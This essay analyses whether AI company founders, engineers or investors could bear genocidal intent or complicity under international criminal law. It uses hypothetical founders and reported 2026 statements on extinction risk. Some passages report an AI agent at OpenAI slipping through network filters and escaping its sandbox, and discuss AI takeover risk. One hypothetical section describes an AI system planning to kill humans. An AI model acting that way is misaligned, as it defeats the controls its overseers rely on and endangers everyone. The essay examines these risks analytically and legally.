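Radoslav Brđanin led the Bosnian Serb authorities in a region of north-western Bosnia in 1992. In November 2003 his trial judges dismissed the genocide charge to the extent that it relied on the extended form of joint criminal enterprise, reasoning that foreseeing that others may commit genocide falls short of special intent. The ICTY's *Decision on Interlocutory Appeal* (2004) reinstated that part of the charge. The appeal judges said the trial judges had confused the elements of the crime with the ways a person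 can be responsible for it. Special intent is an element, so whoever carries out the killings must have it, but another member of the enterprise need only have foreseen that someone would commit a genocidal act with that intent.

Suppose the leaders of a town agree to expel a minority. The mayor wants only the expulsion, but he has heard the militia commander talk about wiping the minority out. If the commander then kills members of the minority to destroy it, the mayor can be guilty of genocide, even though he did not want the genocide or know that it would happen.

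The appeal judges pointed out that aiding and abetting does not require special intent either. But an aider is convicted only of aiding, whereas the tribunal treated members of a joint criminal enterprise as having committed the crime. As an odd result, Krstić, who knew about the genocide, was an aider, while someone who had merely foreseen a genocide could be a perpetrator. In the Stakić case, the trial judges had objected that the extended form of joint criminal enterprise would leave special intent "so watered down that it is extinguished". Ambos also thinks that a perpetrator must have the special intent himself, and that someone who merely foresaw the crime deserves punishment only as an assistant.

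In his separate opinion in Brđanin's case, Shahabuddeen agreed with the result but was uneasy about convicting anyone without intent. He argued that the extended form of joint criminal enterprise is a way of proving special intent, because a person who willingly takes the risk that his partners will commit genocide intends it "if and when" they do. This keeps the intent requirement in name, but it treats a state of mind close to *dolus eventualis* as an intent to destroy, which the tribunal had refused to do for people acting alone.

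After the decision, Brđanin's trial judges acquitted him of genocide in September 2004 and convicted him of other crimes.

Superiors can also be liable without sharing the intent. The Brđanin appeal judges mentioned commanders who knew, or had reason to know, of their subordinates' crimes. Ambos objects that this turns genocide into a crime of negligence for the superior. He would instead punish the superior for failing to supervise.

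### What the ICC Statute changes

The ICC Statute has no extended joint criminal enterprise. Article 25(3) lists the ways of taking part in a crime. Under paragraph (c), an aider must act "for the purpose of facilitating" the crime. Krstić did not support the plan, so he might well have escaped liability under this provision. Paragraph (d) covers people who intentionally contribute to a crime by "a group of persons acting with a common purpose". They need only know that the group intends to commit the crime, so this provision fits Krstić much better.

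Ambos thinks knowledge of the principal's special intent should be enough to make any assistant liable. He warns that a stricter rule would let off many businesses that help destroy a group for profit. That is a good reason for lawmakers to prefer a knowledge standard, but such a standard is hard to reconcile with the word "purpose" in paragraph (c).

Article 28 makes civilian superiors liable for crimes by subordinates under their effective control if the superiors knew of the crimes, or consciously disregarded information that clearly indicated them, and failed to act. This could matter if a single employee has the aim and a chief executive ignores the warnings.

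The Genocide Convention also punishes conspiracy and incitement, and the ICC Statute keeps incitement. Neither offence helps much in prosecuting people who merely know of another person's aim, because the Rwanda tribunal required special intent for both.

### Complicity of states

The same question arose over Serbia's aid to the killers at Srebrenica. The ICJ (2007) treated a state's complicity in genocide as similar to aiding another state's wrongful act. It left open whether an accomplice must share the special intent, because the evidence did not show that Serbia even knew of it. For Serbia to be complicit, its authorities had to have supplied aid after becoming clearly aware that the killers intended to destroy the group, not just that massacres were coming.

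The duty to prevent genocide, which Serbia did breach, requires less knowledge. It begins when a state learns, or should normally have learned, of a serious risk. A state can breach it by doing nothing, even if an effort to stop the killing would have failed. An American general, Wesley Clark, testified that the Serbian president, Slobodan Milošević, told him he had warned the Bosnian Serb commander "not to do this". Milošević denied saying it. If he did say it, the remark suggests that he saw the danger, but not necessarily that he knew of a decision to destroy the community.

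A government that learns that an AI company's founder is trying to exterminate a group would have to use whatever lawful means it has to stop him. But according to the ICJ, the government breaches its duty to prevent genocide only if someone goes on to commit genocide or a related offence, such as conspiracy or attempt. These related offences matter a great deal for a plan to kill everyone, because no court could hear a case after the plan had succeeded.

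### A founder who wants humans to die out

Suppose the founder of an AI company wants humans to die out so that AI systems can have the planet, and he tells a few colleagues. The company builds a system that can design and release a deadly pathogen. He orders the release, and people begin to die. On the assumptions made at the start, he is a principal.

An engineer who knew of another person's genocidal aim and built the release mechanism for his project would be an aider under *Krstić*, even if she worked only for the salary or hoped the project would fail. A colleague who heard him state the aim but sincerely took it for a joke would lack the required knowledge. Someone who ran the company's payroll might know of the aim but contribute too little to be liable.

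Investors' liability depends largely on when they learned of the founder's aim. If a court took the ICJ's approach to Serbia's aid, money paid before then would not make them liable, but a later payment could. A director who controls the data centres and lets the founder keep using them is closer to Krstić, who also let others use resources under his command.

Suppliers of ordinary goods are harder to judge. A chip manufacturer sells the same product to hospitals and banks, and will rarely know what a customer's founder wants. Even if it does, it might rely on the case of Momčilo Perišić, the former head of the Yugoslav army. *Prosecutor V. Perišić (ICTY)* (2017) recounts that the tribunal's appeal judges overturned his conviction for aiding war crimes in February 2013. They held that assistance must be "specifically directed" at the crimes, and that his support for an army fighting a war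 was not. Another panel of appeal judges rejected this requirement less than a year later, so a supplier could not safely count on it. Rejecting the requirement seems right for a supplier who knows the customer's aim, because the lawful uses of a chip do not make that sale innocent.

At the ICC, the engineer could argue that her purpose was to earn a salary, not to facilitate genocide. The prosecutor would then probably turn to paragraph (d), which requires a group with a common purpose. Such a group exists if several of the founder's colleagues share his aim, but if everyone else merely knows of it, the engineer could argue that there is no such group. The wording permits this argument, although it would be strange for her to be less likely to be held liable because fewer people wanted the killing.

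If nobody aims to destroy a group, the engineers and investors have no principal to aid. The extended form of joint criminal enterprise would not make them liable either, because some participant must still have special intent. It also requires a plan to commit some other crime, and building a lawful product is not a crime.

Someone other than the founder may have the aim. One engineer who wants humans gone could disable the safeguards and release the pathogen, and colleagues who knowingly helped her would be aiders. An investor might also have the aim while the founder he pays wants only to get rich. The investor could be a principal if he controlled the founder closely enough to commit the crime through him, but that control would be difficult to prove if the founder had plans of his own.

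### An AI system with the aim

Now suppose nobody at the company wants humans to die out, but its AI system acts to bring this about. It works out ways to kill people and changes its plans when something gets in the way, much as an agent with an intention would on Bratman's account. A prosecutor might want to treat the system as the principal and the engineers who knew about its behaviour as aiders.

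An engineer cannot be an accomplice to genocide by an AI system, because only persons can commit genocide. Article VI of the Convention, which the ICJ quotes, provides for the trial of "persons charged with genocide", and the ICC can try only natural persons, meaning human beings. An AI system is not a person in this sense, even if it has something that philosophers would call an intention, so its conduct cannot be the crime on which an accomplice's liability depends. A prosecutor does not have to identify the principal, but must still prove that a person committed the genocide.

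Criminal law covers people who cause harm through someone or something that cannot be guilty. If a man sends a small child to deliver a poisoned cake, the man is the poisoner, and the court asks what he intended. Similarly, an engineer who releases the system in order to kill everyone is a principal. An engineer who releases it for profit, certain that it will kill everyone, has oblique intention and is guilty of genocide only if the court accepts knowledge as enough.

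Lawmakers could make AI systems legal persons, but a court would then have to decide whether a system can have special intent before convicting any human of assisting it. Making it an offence to release a system known to act in this way would be simpler, because the prosecutor would have to prove only what the human knew.

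## What AI builders have said about humans being replaced

No head of a leading AI laboratory is known to have said that they want humans to die out, as the founder in that example did. Some researchers have said that machines will succeed humans, and a few have welcomed this. Many more people in the industry have said that their own technology might kill everyone. A stated aim would matter a great deal in court, because the ICJ's inference test makes it hard to prove an aim from conduct that profit or curiosity explains just as well.

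Predicting an outcome, approving of it and aiming for it are easy to confuse. A woman who expects her father to die this winter is making a prediction. If she thinks his death would be a mercy, she approves of it. She aims to kill him only if she sets out to bring about his death. A court might treat her approval as a motive, but it would still need evidence that she acted on it. If she tells the doctor her father has a one in ten chance of dying, she is probably asking for help.

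### Machines as successors

In *Mind Children* (1988), the roboticist Hans Moravec described a future in which the human race has been "swept away by the tide of cultural change" and replaced by its artificial offspring. He compared the machines to children who eventually make their own way while their ageing parents fade out. His scenario involves no killing, and he thought people might carry on by moving their minds into computers, so it is unclear whether everyone would die.

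In a later book, *Robot* (1999), Moravec went beyond prediction and advised people to give the machines every advantage and "bow out when we can no longer contribute". Taken alone, this is a recommendation to help machines replace humans. But in the same book he proposed taxing companies run by robots to support a retired human population, so he presumably expected humans to still be around.

Richard Sutton, a Canadian computer scientist who shared the 2024 Turing Award for his work on reinforcement learning, has made similar claims for years. In a 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he gave an argument in four steps:

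1. No government or organisation can decide for humanity as a whole.
2. Researchers will eventually work out how intelligence functions.
3. They will not stop at the human level.
4. Over time, the most intelligent agents will gain resources and power.

Sutton concluded that succession is inevitable, but the successors he had in mind could be AI systems or people enhanced by AI. He was predicting what many people will do, and someone could accept every step of his argument and still be horrified by the conclusion.

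In *The future of AI*, a talk recorded in February, Sutton (2026) called AI "the inevitable next big step in the development of the universe" and said that people should therefore embrace it with courage and pride. The Schwartz Reisman Institute's *What is the future of AI alignment?* recounts a talk in which he argued that it would be unethical to treat powerful AI systems as slaves, and that humans should not resist their rise. He has also opposed centralised control of AI based on fear, comparing it to centralised control of people.

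A prosecutor could quote all this as approval of replacement, but it is less clear what Sutton approves of. According to the NUS's *Experience beats knowledge*, he expected super-intelligent agents to take several decades and thought the outcome would be an "unalloyed good" for the world. In a speech reported in the Shanghai government's *AI fear exaggerated* (2025), he said some people and organisations stoke fear of AI because they benefit from it. Someone who thinks the fear is exaggerated probably does not expect a massacre. Sutton seems to picture a handover, and nothing in these talks suggests he would consider his research a failure if humans were still flourishing afterwards.

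Daniel Faggella, who runs a market research firm, uses the term "worthy successor" for a posthuman intelligence so capable and so morally valuable that people would gladly let it, instead of humanity, determine the future of life. He does not think every powerful AI would qualify, and he has called for international coordination to keep laboratories from racing to build an unworthy one. His definition concerns who decides the future and leaves open whether humans would survive.

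The early writing on effective accelerationism, a movement for faster technological progress, is more indifferent to humans than hostile to them. In 2022 its founders, including the physicist Guillaume Verdon under the pseudonym Beff Jezos, wrote that the movement has "no particular allegiance to the biological substrate for intelligence and life". They wanted intelligence to spread through the universe, and that goal would still be met if humans survived and spread alongside the machines.

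The best-known remark by a powerful person is attributed to Larry Page, who co-founded Google. He reportedly called Elon Musk a "speciesist" during an argument at a party in California, because Musk worried about machines replacing humans. According to the physicist Max Tegmark's account in *Life 3.0* (2017), Page said that digital life was a natural and desirable next step in cosmic evolution, and that things would almost certainly go well if people let digital minds be free. Walter Isaacson told a similar story in his 2023 biography of Musk, but accounts differ over whether the party was in 2013 or 2015.

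A court should be careful with this story. Musk later competed with Google and has often given his argument with Page as a reason for helping to found OpenAI, and Tegmark's institute had received money from him. Even if Page used the word, calling someone a speciesist accuses them of giving too little weight to the interests of other kinds of beings, and people make the same accusation against meat-eaters without wanting humans to disappear.

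| Person | Attitude expressed | Role in building AI |
|---|---|---|
| Moravec | Predicts replacement and largely approves | Built mobile robots at Carnegie Mellon University; no frontier AI models |
| Sutton | Predicts succession and approves | Developed learning methods that the leading laboratories use, and helped lead a DeepMind office until 2023; does not run a leading laboratory |
| Faggella | Approves, if the successor is worthy | Writes and organises events; does not build AI systems |
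| Verdon | Indifferent to whether intelligence is biological | Founded a company that designs computer chips; no frontier AI models |
| Page | Reportedly approves of digital life as a next step | Ran Google when it bought DeepMind, and is still a major shareholder in its parent company; left as chief executive in 2019 |

The people who have written most plainly about humans being replaced have had little control over frontier systems. Page has had great influence over a leading laboratory, but the evidence of his views is second-hand and about a decade old.

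Attitudes can also change between the work and the trial. At a lecture in Toronto in November 2026, Geoffrey Hinton, whose research on neural networks underlies most current AI, said that he and his colleagues had long assumed it would be good if the networks became more intelligent than people. Field (2026) reports in *'Sock puppets'* that Hinton now says nobody knows how to keep such systems under control. He had earlier hoped for smarter machines, which is different from hoping for a future without humans. A court would have to ask what he believed when he did the work.

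### Extinction as a risk of the work

The people who run the leading AI laboratories mostly describe extinction as a danger. In May 2023, Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic signed a one-sentence statement by the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit. It called for making it a global priority to reduce "the risk of extinction from AI", alongside pandemics and nuclear war. After signing it, none of them could plausibly claim never to have considered the possibility. But the statement gives no probability, and it was meant to get people to prevent extinction.

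Some builders have estimated the risk of disaster. Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, said in a 2011 interview that the chance of human extinction within a year of something like human-level AI was maybe 5%, maybe 50%, and that he didn't think anyone had a good estimate. Amodei said in September 2025 that there was a 25% chance of things going "really, really badly", which can include disasters well short of extinction. In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade at more than 10%.

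Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, objects that such figures sound scientific but have no data behind them. That is a good reason not to use Hubinger's number as a forecast, but a weaker reason not to use it in court, where it would be evidence of what Hubinger believed. A man who says his car's brakes have a one in ten chance of failing may have no statistics, but he cannot later claim he thought they were fine.

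A more serious difficulty is that such an estimate usually covers the whole industry. Suppose a chief executive thinks the chance of extinction is 25% if her company continues, and 30% if it closes and leaves the field to less careful rivals. She believes that staying in business lowers the risk by five percentage points, but quoting only the 25% would make her sound as though she had accepted a one in four chance of killing everyone.

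Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, justifies Anthropic's existence by arguing that careful development could reduce the overall risk from AI below what it would be without the company, and that "with the right choices" the risks can become very small. He also admits that being ahead accelerates the whole field. If sincere, this is a belief about how to keep humans alive. It is also convenient for anyone who wants to run an AI company, so a court would want to know whether Anthropic's leaders had tested it and what they said to each other about it.

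In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei (2026) calls the belief that doom is inevitable both false and self-fulfilling. Sutton and Amodei can agree that machines will become more capable than people and still disagree about whether human choices will affect what happens next.

Some statements are quoted without the context they need. In 2015, a few months before he helped to found OpenAI, Sam Altman told a conference that AI would most likely lead to the end of the world, but that there would be great companies in the meantime. The remark reads much more like a dark joke than a literal prediction, and OpenAI's founders announced that they wanted AI to benefit humanity. A prosecutor who relied on the remark would have to show that Altman meant it.

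Anthropic warned investors in its stock market prospectus that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", according to Nolan (2026) in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*. The Straits Times' *Anthropic warns AI may pose ‘existential risks to humanity’ in IPO filing* (2026) adds that the company stressed the need to keep releasing models to stay competitive. Lawyers weigh every word of a prospectus, and companies going public list almost everything that could go wrong, since investors may sue over a risk left out. The warning therefore shows that Anthropic's management knew of the possibility, but gives little indication of how likely they thought it was.

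In November 2026, Paul Christiano gave a stronger warning than most. He had helped to invent the method of training AI models on human feedback, and had recently joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit that oversees OpenAI. He told the audience in Toronto that there was "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years". A week later, he said the risk over the next year alone was closer to 10% than to 1%, and "significantly more" if developers raced ahead without precautions, as Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*. He was speaking as a private citizen, not for the board.

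Christiano uses "takeover" to mean that AI systems pursuing their own goals would run things, and that a person trying to stop them would have about as much chance as one trying to stop the US military. Wells (2026), in *Driverless*, quotes him as calling this "a terrible situation" in which many people would quite likely die. Humans could lose control without dying out, so someone certain of a takeover could still doubt that humans would be replaced. Christiano also strongly disapproves of such an outcome. His warning could matter more for the people who heard it, since a board member or executive who learns of a danger from a colleague can less easily deny knowing about it.

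Critics disagree about whether executives believe what they say. In *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, Lennard (2026) argues that talk of an apocalypse draws attention away from data centres and military AI while executives get very rich. By contrast, Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, wrote that AI's developers sincerely think the technology may kill everyone by the end of the decade. His post, reproduced in Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026), also says that executives sound calmer in the press than in private.

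If the sceptics are right, the executives' public warnings are poor evidence that they foresaw anything, and an executive who did not believe the warnings would have a better defence than one who did. Internal messages would be stronger evidence of foresight than anything these executives have published if Coxon is right. But he also describes them as afraid, which is evidence against intent, because people seldom fear what they are trying to achieve.

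### Pauses and delays in 2026

Someone who wants a result does not usually act to make it less likely. On Bratman's account of intention, an AI builder who aimed at human extinction would have little reason to stop work when a safeguard failed.

During an OpenAI training run on 20 September 2026, an AI agent that was supposed to search a stored copy of the web found a gap in the company's network filters and reached a public chatbot, which the company had assumed was impossible. OpenAI halted the run. IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026) reports that the company then paused all other training and evaluation of its most capable models until it had fixed the gap and tested the system further. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, dated 18 November, lists sandboxes, closed environments meant to contain a model, as the company's safeguard during research.

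Heath (2026), in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, reports that OpenAI had also paused frontier training in August, before the September pause, and moved resources towards safety after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox. In late September, OpenAI said that developers should have structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier reinforcement learning run. However, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* describes full safety cases, which are rigorous, evidence-based arguments about risk, as an aspiration that the company is still working towards. A prosecutor could use this as an admission that OpenAI had gone ahead with training without them, while the defence could use it as proof that the company was trying to do better.

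Anthropic's delay is somewhat better evidence of concern, because it did not follow an incident. Amodei announced on 30 November that the company had put off pretraining its next model from November to January to improve the model's alignment and better secure its weights, the files that contain a trained model. Rojas (2026) adds in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* that Anthropic was moving more than 100 technical employees from advancing its models to safety-related work. In September, Amodei (2026) had already called in *We Must Pace the Frontier* for slower progress so that risk prevention could keep up.

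A company may also improve security to protect trade secrets, or take precautions because it has to reassure customers and regulators after losing control of an agent. But a court need not find that the motive was pure, because a factory owner who installs sprinklers only at the insurer's insistence still does not want a fire.

A builder who wanted a worthy successor to replace humanity would still take some precautions, such as delaying training to make sure that the successor had good values and guarding the weights against thieves. Precautions alone therefore don't show that a builder wants humans to survive, and a court would have to look at what they protect. Work on making a model obey people, or on keeping it from helping to build biological weapons, protects humans, while work on making sure that a model flourishes without them would suggest that the builder wants them replaced. OpenAI's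 restrictions on internet access fit the ordinary explanation that the company wants to keep control of its own systems.

Critics say these measures fall well short of the danger. Christiano wants laboratories to stop improving their training algorithms "right now", because their security is too weak to keep others from stealing the results. He thinks fixing that would take at least months, and possibly six to twelve, which is longer than a six-week delay. Coxon said when he resigned that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic was acting responsibly, though neither company had yet announced these latest steps. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei asserts, with little argument, that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job.

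Amodei answers that a full stop is neither feasible nor desirable, since authoritarian states might build powerful AI first and the world would lose the benefits. He says that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that safe AI was impossible. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces a passage in which he calls six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Comparing the pause with those gaps is a fair way to judge how far it sets Anthropic back, but it is a poor way to judge how much safer the pause makes anyone else.

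The critics may well be right that the precautions are inadequate, and this could help a court decide whether a builder was reckless. But inadequate precautions are weak evidence that the builder aimed to make humans disappear. A driver who brakes too late in fog has taken a bad risk with other people's lives, but the skid marks suggest that he was trying not to hit them. A prosecutor would need to show that the precautions were a sham, for example with messages in which executives planned to announce a pause while continuing the same training elsewhere.

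## Whether a builder who accepts replacement could have genocidal intent

No real builder is known to aim at human extinction, and few people explain their reasons precisely enough to show where the legal theories disagree. Invented builders are easier to compare. Each of these five founders runs an AI company and makes its final decisions:

- Anna wants humans to die out because she thinks the world would be better without them.
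- Ben has nothing against humans, but his AI systems need the land and electricity that humans use, and he expects humans to switch the systems off if they can.
- Clara wants AI successors to flourish. She is practically certain that humans will die out as a result, but would not mind if they survived.
- David wants to build useful and profitable AI. He puts the chance of human extinction at 20% and goes ahead.
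- Emma expects people to have fewer and fewer children once AI companions are everywhere, until nobody is left after many generations.

As before, assume that each project affects a protected group and that someone commits one of the five genocidal acts against it.

Most legal writing about genocide and AI concerns other problems, such as weapons and online incitement. For example, the Lemkin Institute's *Statement on Artificial Intelligence, War, and the New Dystopia* (2026) condemns the use of AI to speed up the killing of civilians in war. Émile Torres's criticism of longtermism, a philosophy that gives great weight to the distant future, is closer to the founders' case. In *The fight over a 'dangerous' ideology shaping AI debate*, Boyle (2023) reports that Torres, a former supporter of longtermism, thinks it rests on the kind of principles people once used to justify genocide. Torres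 is making a moral comparison there, not accusing any developer of the crime.

*International Criminal Law and the Future of Humanity* proposes a new crime of omnicide, the intentional destruction of humanity, and argues that omnicide is not a special case of genocide or of crimes against humanity. It calls for a separate convention because new technologies could allow many states and private actors to end humanity on their own. If the paper is right, a prosecutor who charged any of the five founders with genocide would be using the wrong law. Even under a law against omnicide, a court would have to decide whether Clara's certainty made the destruction "intentional". Applying the law of genocide to the founders means extending it to cases its drafters did not have in mind.

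### The five founders compared

The table leaves aside the words "as such", which cause a separate problem for anyone who would end the whole species.

| Founder | Would the project fail if humans survived? | Purpose-based reading | Greenawalt's formula | Ambos's division by rank | Ireland's formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna wants humans gone | Yes | Intent | Intent | Intent | Intent |
| Ben needs humans gone | Yes | Intent | Intent | Intent | Intent |
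| Clara is practically certain they will die out | No | No intent | Only if the project is a campaign targeting a group | No intent | Intent |
| David sees a 20% risk | No | No intent | No intent | No intent | Probably no intent |
| Emma expects a voluntary decline | No | No intent | No intent | No intent | Doubtful |

Anna is the simplest case. She would have failed if humans and AI systems flourished together, so her aim counts as intent under every reading.

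Ben intends the destruction as a means only if his plan requires it. Humans have no other planet to move to, so a plan to take everything they live on is very hard to distinguish from a plan to destroy them, even if Ben says he would be just as happy for them to move. If he could spare enough land for ten million people, he would still intend to destroy the rest, and the definition of genocide covers an intent to destroy a group "in part".

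The builder's fear of interference is a weaker ground for finding intent. He could prevent people from switching off his systems without killing them, so a court would have to find out how he meant to stop them. If he chose to kill them, their destruction would be an intermediate goal like the one the German judges considered in Rwabukombe's case.

Special intent depends on what a person is trying to do, so David does not have it merely because he is risking more lives than any perpetrator of genocide has taken. With about eight billion people alive, a 20% chance of killing everyone means an expected 1.6 billion deaths. At the ICC, David might not even have general intent, because he is not aware that anyone's death "will occur in the ordinary course of events".

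Ireland's formula requires the group's destruction to be a "natural and probable consequence", and a result with a 20% chance is not probable in the ordinary sense. However, GCN's *Ireland joins International Court of Justice genocide case against Israel* quotes a passage in which Ireland would infer intent wherever "a reasonable person would have foreseen" such a consequence. If competent researchers would have put the risk at 70%, David could have genocidal intent under this standard even though he honestly believed it was 20%.

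Informed Comment (2025) defends Ireland's approach by comparing the perpetrator to someone who keeps shooting towards a crowd and eventually kills a person. The comparison supports a murder conviction but does not show that the shooter was trying to destroy a group. It also fits David badly, since someone who keeps shooting towards a crowd is almost certain to hit a person.

Emma's prediction depends on what other people choose. If women everywhere had 0.7 children on average, each generation would be about a third as large as the one before. After fifteen generations, or roughly 450 years, the population would be

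8,000,000,000 ÷ 3¹⁵ ≈ 560

Emma may think this likely, but she can hardly be practically certain what people will want four centuries from now. A lawyer using Ireland's formula might call the decline a probable consequence of her products. The defence would answer that the decline follows from billions of free decisions, and that governments also expect smaller families when they send more girls to school. If Emma had designed the companions to keep people childless so that the species would end, she would share Anna's aim.

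Ireland's formula is also only a proposal. When Ireland intervened in the Gaza case, the International Court of Justice (2025) explained that the court's interpretation of a treaty binds states that intervene in this way. Ireland also intervened in the Myanmar case, so it must accept, at least for that case, a judgment that mostly restated the orthodox definition.

### Why Clara is the hard case

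Clara shares almost everything that makes Anna dangerous. She is equally sure that humans will die out, and she carries on even though she can prevent it. She differs from Anna only in her aim, and that difference would not help the victims. But she is also in the same position as the energy minister who floods the valley, and the purpose-based reading does not cover him.

Like the man with the unreliable bomb, Clara might think her project has only a one in five chance of working, but that humans will certainly die out if it does. David is closer to the man with the reliable bomb, since he expects his project to work and sees a one in five chance that it will kill everyone. The overall risk of extinction is 20% in both cases, but if oblique intention requires only practical certainty about the result of the plan succeeding, only Clara has it. On a literal reading of Article 30 of the ICC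 Statute, neither has it, because neither is aware that extinction "will occur". A prosecutor relying on knowledge would therefore have to settle which certainty the law requires before using Clara's predictions against her.

The prosecutor might also argue that Clara does aim at human extinction, because it is too close to what she wants. Duff's view of the man who blows up an occupied plane gives this some support. The argument is reasonable if Clara's systems will cover all the farmland while people still depend on it, because those people are trapped, as the valley people would be if the minister flooded the valley before they could leave. It is weak if humans instead lose their jobs and influence and slowly disappear, since their disappearance is then a separate event that her systems do not require. No international tribunal has used this argument to convict someone of genocide.

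Ambos argues that people can only hope for a group's future destruction and cannot *know* of it, which could help Clara even under a knowledge-based reading. This seems too strong. A woman who locks the only exit of a burning theatre knows what will happen, and Article 30 itself refers to awareness that a consequence will occur. But the argument has some force for a technology that nobody has built before. A court would need to know whether Clara's certainty was a settled belief supported by tests or just a mood.

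### Why it helps to be the leader

Suppose a technician at Anna's company releases a deadly pathogen on her orders. He knows her aim but does not share it, and he acts for his salary. Ambos would convict him as a principal, because a subordinate only needs to know of his leaders' aim. On the same theory, neither Clara nor her technicians would be guilty, although Clara started her project, could stop it tomorrow and is just as certain of the result.

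Ambos thinks it unrealistic to require foot soldiers to will a group's destruction, because they normally lack the means to bring it about. But leaders can start a campaign of destruction, and he writes that they "can and must act with the ulterior intent" that defines genocide. This reasoning fits a campaign like the Holocaust, whose leaders wanted to destroy the group, but it fits a dangerous technology much less well, because one person may have the power to destroy a group without wanting to.

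Clara would have less protection under the approach of William Schabas, who wrote a standard work on genocide. Ambos records in a note that Schabas moved to a knowledge-based approach in his second edition and would judge perpetrators and accomplices alike by "their knowledge of the plan or policy". Clara's rank would then not protect her, but her plan is to build successors, so to convict her a court would have to treat a plan with a known destructive effect as a plan to destroy.

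The law could reverse the scheme and require less to convict people with more power. This has moral appeal, since Clara could save everyone by stopping work, while a soldier who refuses to shoot may only be replaced. But Ambos's concern about politicised accusations is strongest here, because leaders are who opponents most want to accuse. If knowledge alone were enough to convict leaders, a president who approves coal power stations while believing that rising seas will destroy an island nation might be guilty of genocide. Greenawalt's requirement of a campaign that targets a group would exclude that president, and probably Clara too.

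### "As such" and the whole species

Anyone who ended humanity would also destroy every nation, ethnic group and religion, but they may not have intended to destroy any of these groups "as such". This makes genocidal intent difficult to prove even for Anna, who wants to end humanity. If a court accepted humanity itself as a protected group, she would have no defence on this point. Otherwise the prosecutor would have to choose a group of one of the four listed kinds, such as the Danes, and prove that Anna intended to destroy the Danes as such.

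Anna's lawyers could argue that she has never thought about the Danes. The International Law Commission required an intent to destroy the group as a separate and distinct entity, and Anna makes no distinction between Danes and anyone else. If all Danes became Germans tomorrow, the Danish nation would disappear, but she would be no closer to her goal. Similarly, we would not normally say that someone who hates every passenger on a bus has singled out the Catholics among them. *International Criminal Law and the Future of Humanity* gives this argument some support by treating omnicide as a separate crime.

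The prosecutor would reply that destroying all groups includes destroying each one. If everyone except the Danes died, Anna would regard her work as unfinished and go after them. Their destruction is therefore part of her aim, not a by-product of it. Her aim also meets the international courts' requirement of physical or biological destruction, because she wants every Dane to die.

The prosecutor could add that Anna should not benefit from the size of her ambition. A founder who wanted to kill every people except her own would intend to destroy the Danes along with the others. In the Bosnian case, the ICJ refused to treat "non-Serbs" as a group, but it still examined the intent towards Bosnia's Muslims. It would be strange if the founder could escape a genocide conviction by deciding to kill her own people too.

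Which side has the better argument depends on whether "as such" describes what Anna wants to destroy or why she wants to destroy it. Courts have mainly used the phrase in the first sense, which favours the prosecutor. The second sense favours the defence, because her reasons have nothing to do with anyone being Danish. The history also favours the defence, since the delegates in 1948 were thinking of people who pick out particular groups. On balance, the words seem to cover Anna, but a judge could reasonably acquit her of genocide and turn to extermination instead.

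Much of the difficulty disappears if the plan has stages. If Anna first releases her pathogen on a remote island to kill the nation living there before anyone can send help, she has chosen a particular national group and aims to destroy it. Her plans for everyone else do not make that intent less specific.

The reply that an aim of destroying all groups includes an aim of destroying each one does not work against Clara, because she does not aim to destroy humanity. She would not regard her work as unfinished if the Danes survived, or if everyone did.

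### Building AI as a rival explanation

A court would not know at the start of a trial that Clara is indifferent to human survival. It would have to decide whether a founder who built powerful systems wanted humans gone, needed them gone or only expected them to disappear. Without direct evidence of a plan, it would have to apply the "only reasonable inference" test, under which it could find genocidal intent only if the evidence reasonably supported no other conclusion.

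The ICJ applies this test to states, but Clara could expect a similar one in a criminal court. The rule of inference is not specific to genocide (Verfassungsblog 2026). Milanovic, writing on EJIL: Talk!, considers the standard of proof in the Bosnian and Croatian cases practically indistinguishable from proof beyond reasonable doubt.

Clara hires researchers, buys chips, trains models and puts them in charge of factories and power stations. Someone who wanted money would do all this, and so would a scientist who wanted to understand intelligence or a founder who cared about AI successors. Under Klamberg's method, a court must ask whether the evidence supports such an explanation and whether that explanation excludes genocidal intent.

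Clara's accounts, research papers and speeches could easily support the explanation that she wanted money, knowledge or successors. But proof that she wanted money would not be enough, because Ben may want money too, and the Myanmar judgment confirms that genocidal intent can exist alongside other aims. Her explanation must also be that she was not trying to destroy anyone. Nothing in her ordinary work makes that explanation unreasonable, so a court could not infer from that work that she aimed to destroy anyone.

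*The Rohingya genocide ruling, explained* reports that the judges in the Myanmar case found many features of the operations "inconsistent with an intent to carry out counter-insurgency operations". A prosecutor would need to find similar features in Clara's project. Larger models and faster training would not qualify, because the features must be things that someone who wanted only profit, science or successors would have been very unlikely to do.

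Clara would not have to prove her explanation. Just Security makes a similar point about Myanmar, which did not have to disprove genocidal intent but took a risk if it left the evidence unexplained. An individual has more protection than a state because the ICC Statute forbids judges to treat a defendant's silence as evidence of guilt.

Ireland also accepts the inference test. According to a comment in Irish Legal News, its position is that genocidal intent must be the only explanation for the evidence, though other aims may exist alongside it. Under Ireland's definition of intent, however, Clara's defence would lead to her conviction, because she would be telling the court that she foresaw the destruction and went ahead.

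### Evidence that would turn foresight into an aim

The company's plans would be the best place to look for evidence of intent. Suppose investigators find an energy budget that, from 2060, gives the systems all the farmland and electricity that humans need. This suggests that the project depends on human absence, but Clara could answer that the planners only expected everyone to be gone by then. Investigators would then need to know what the company planned to do if people were still there. An instruction to wait or find another site would support her, while an instruction to cut off the food supply would show that she had adopted Ben's aim.

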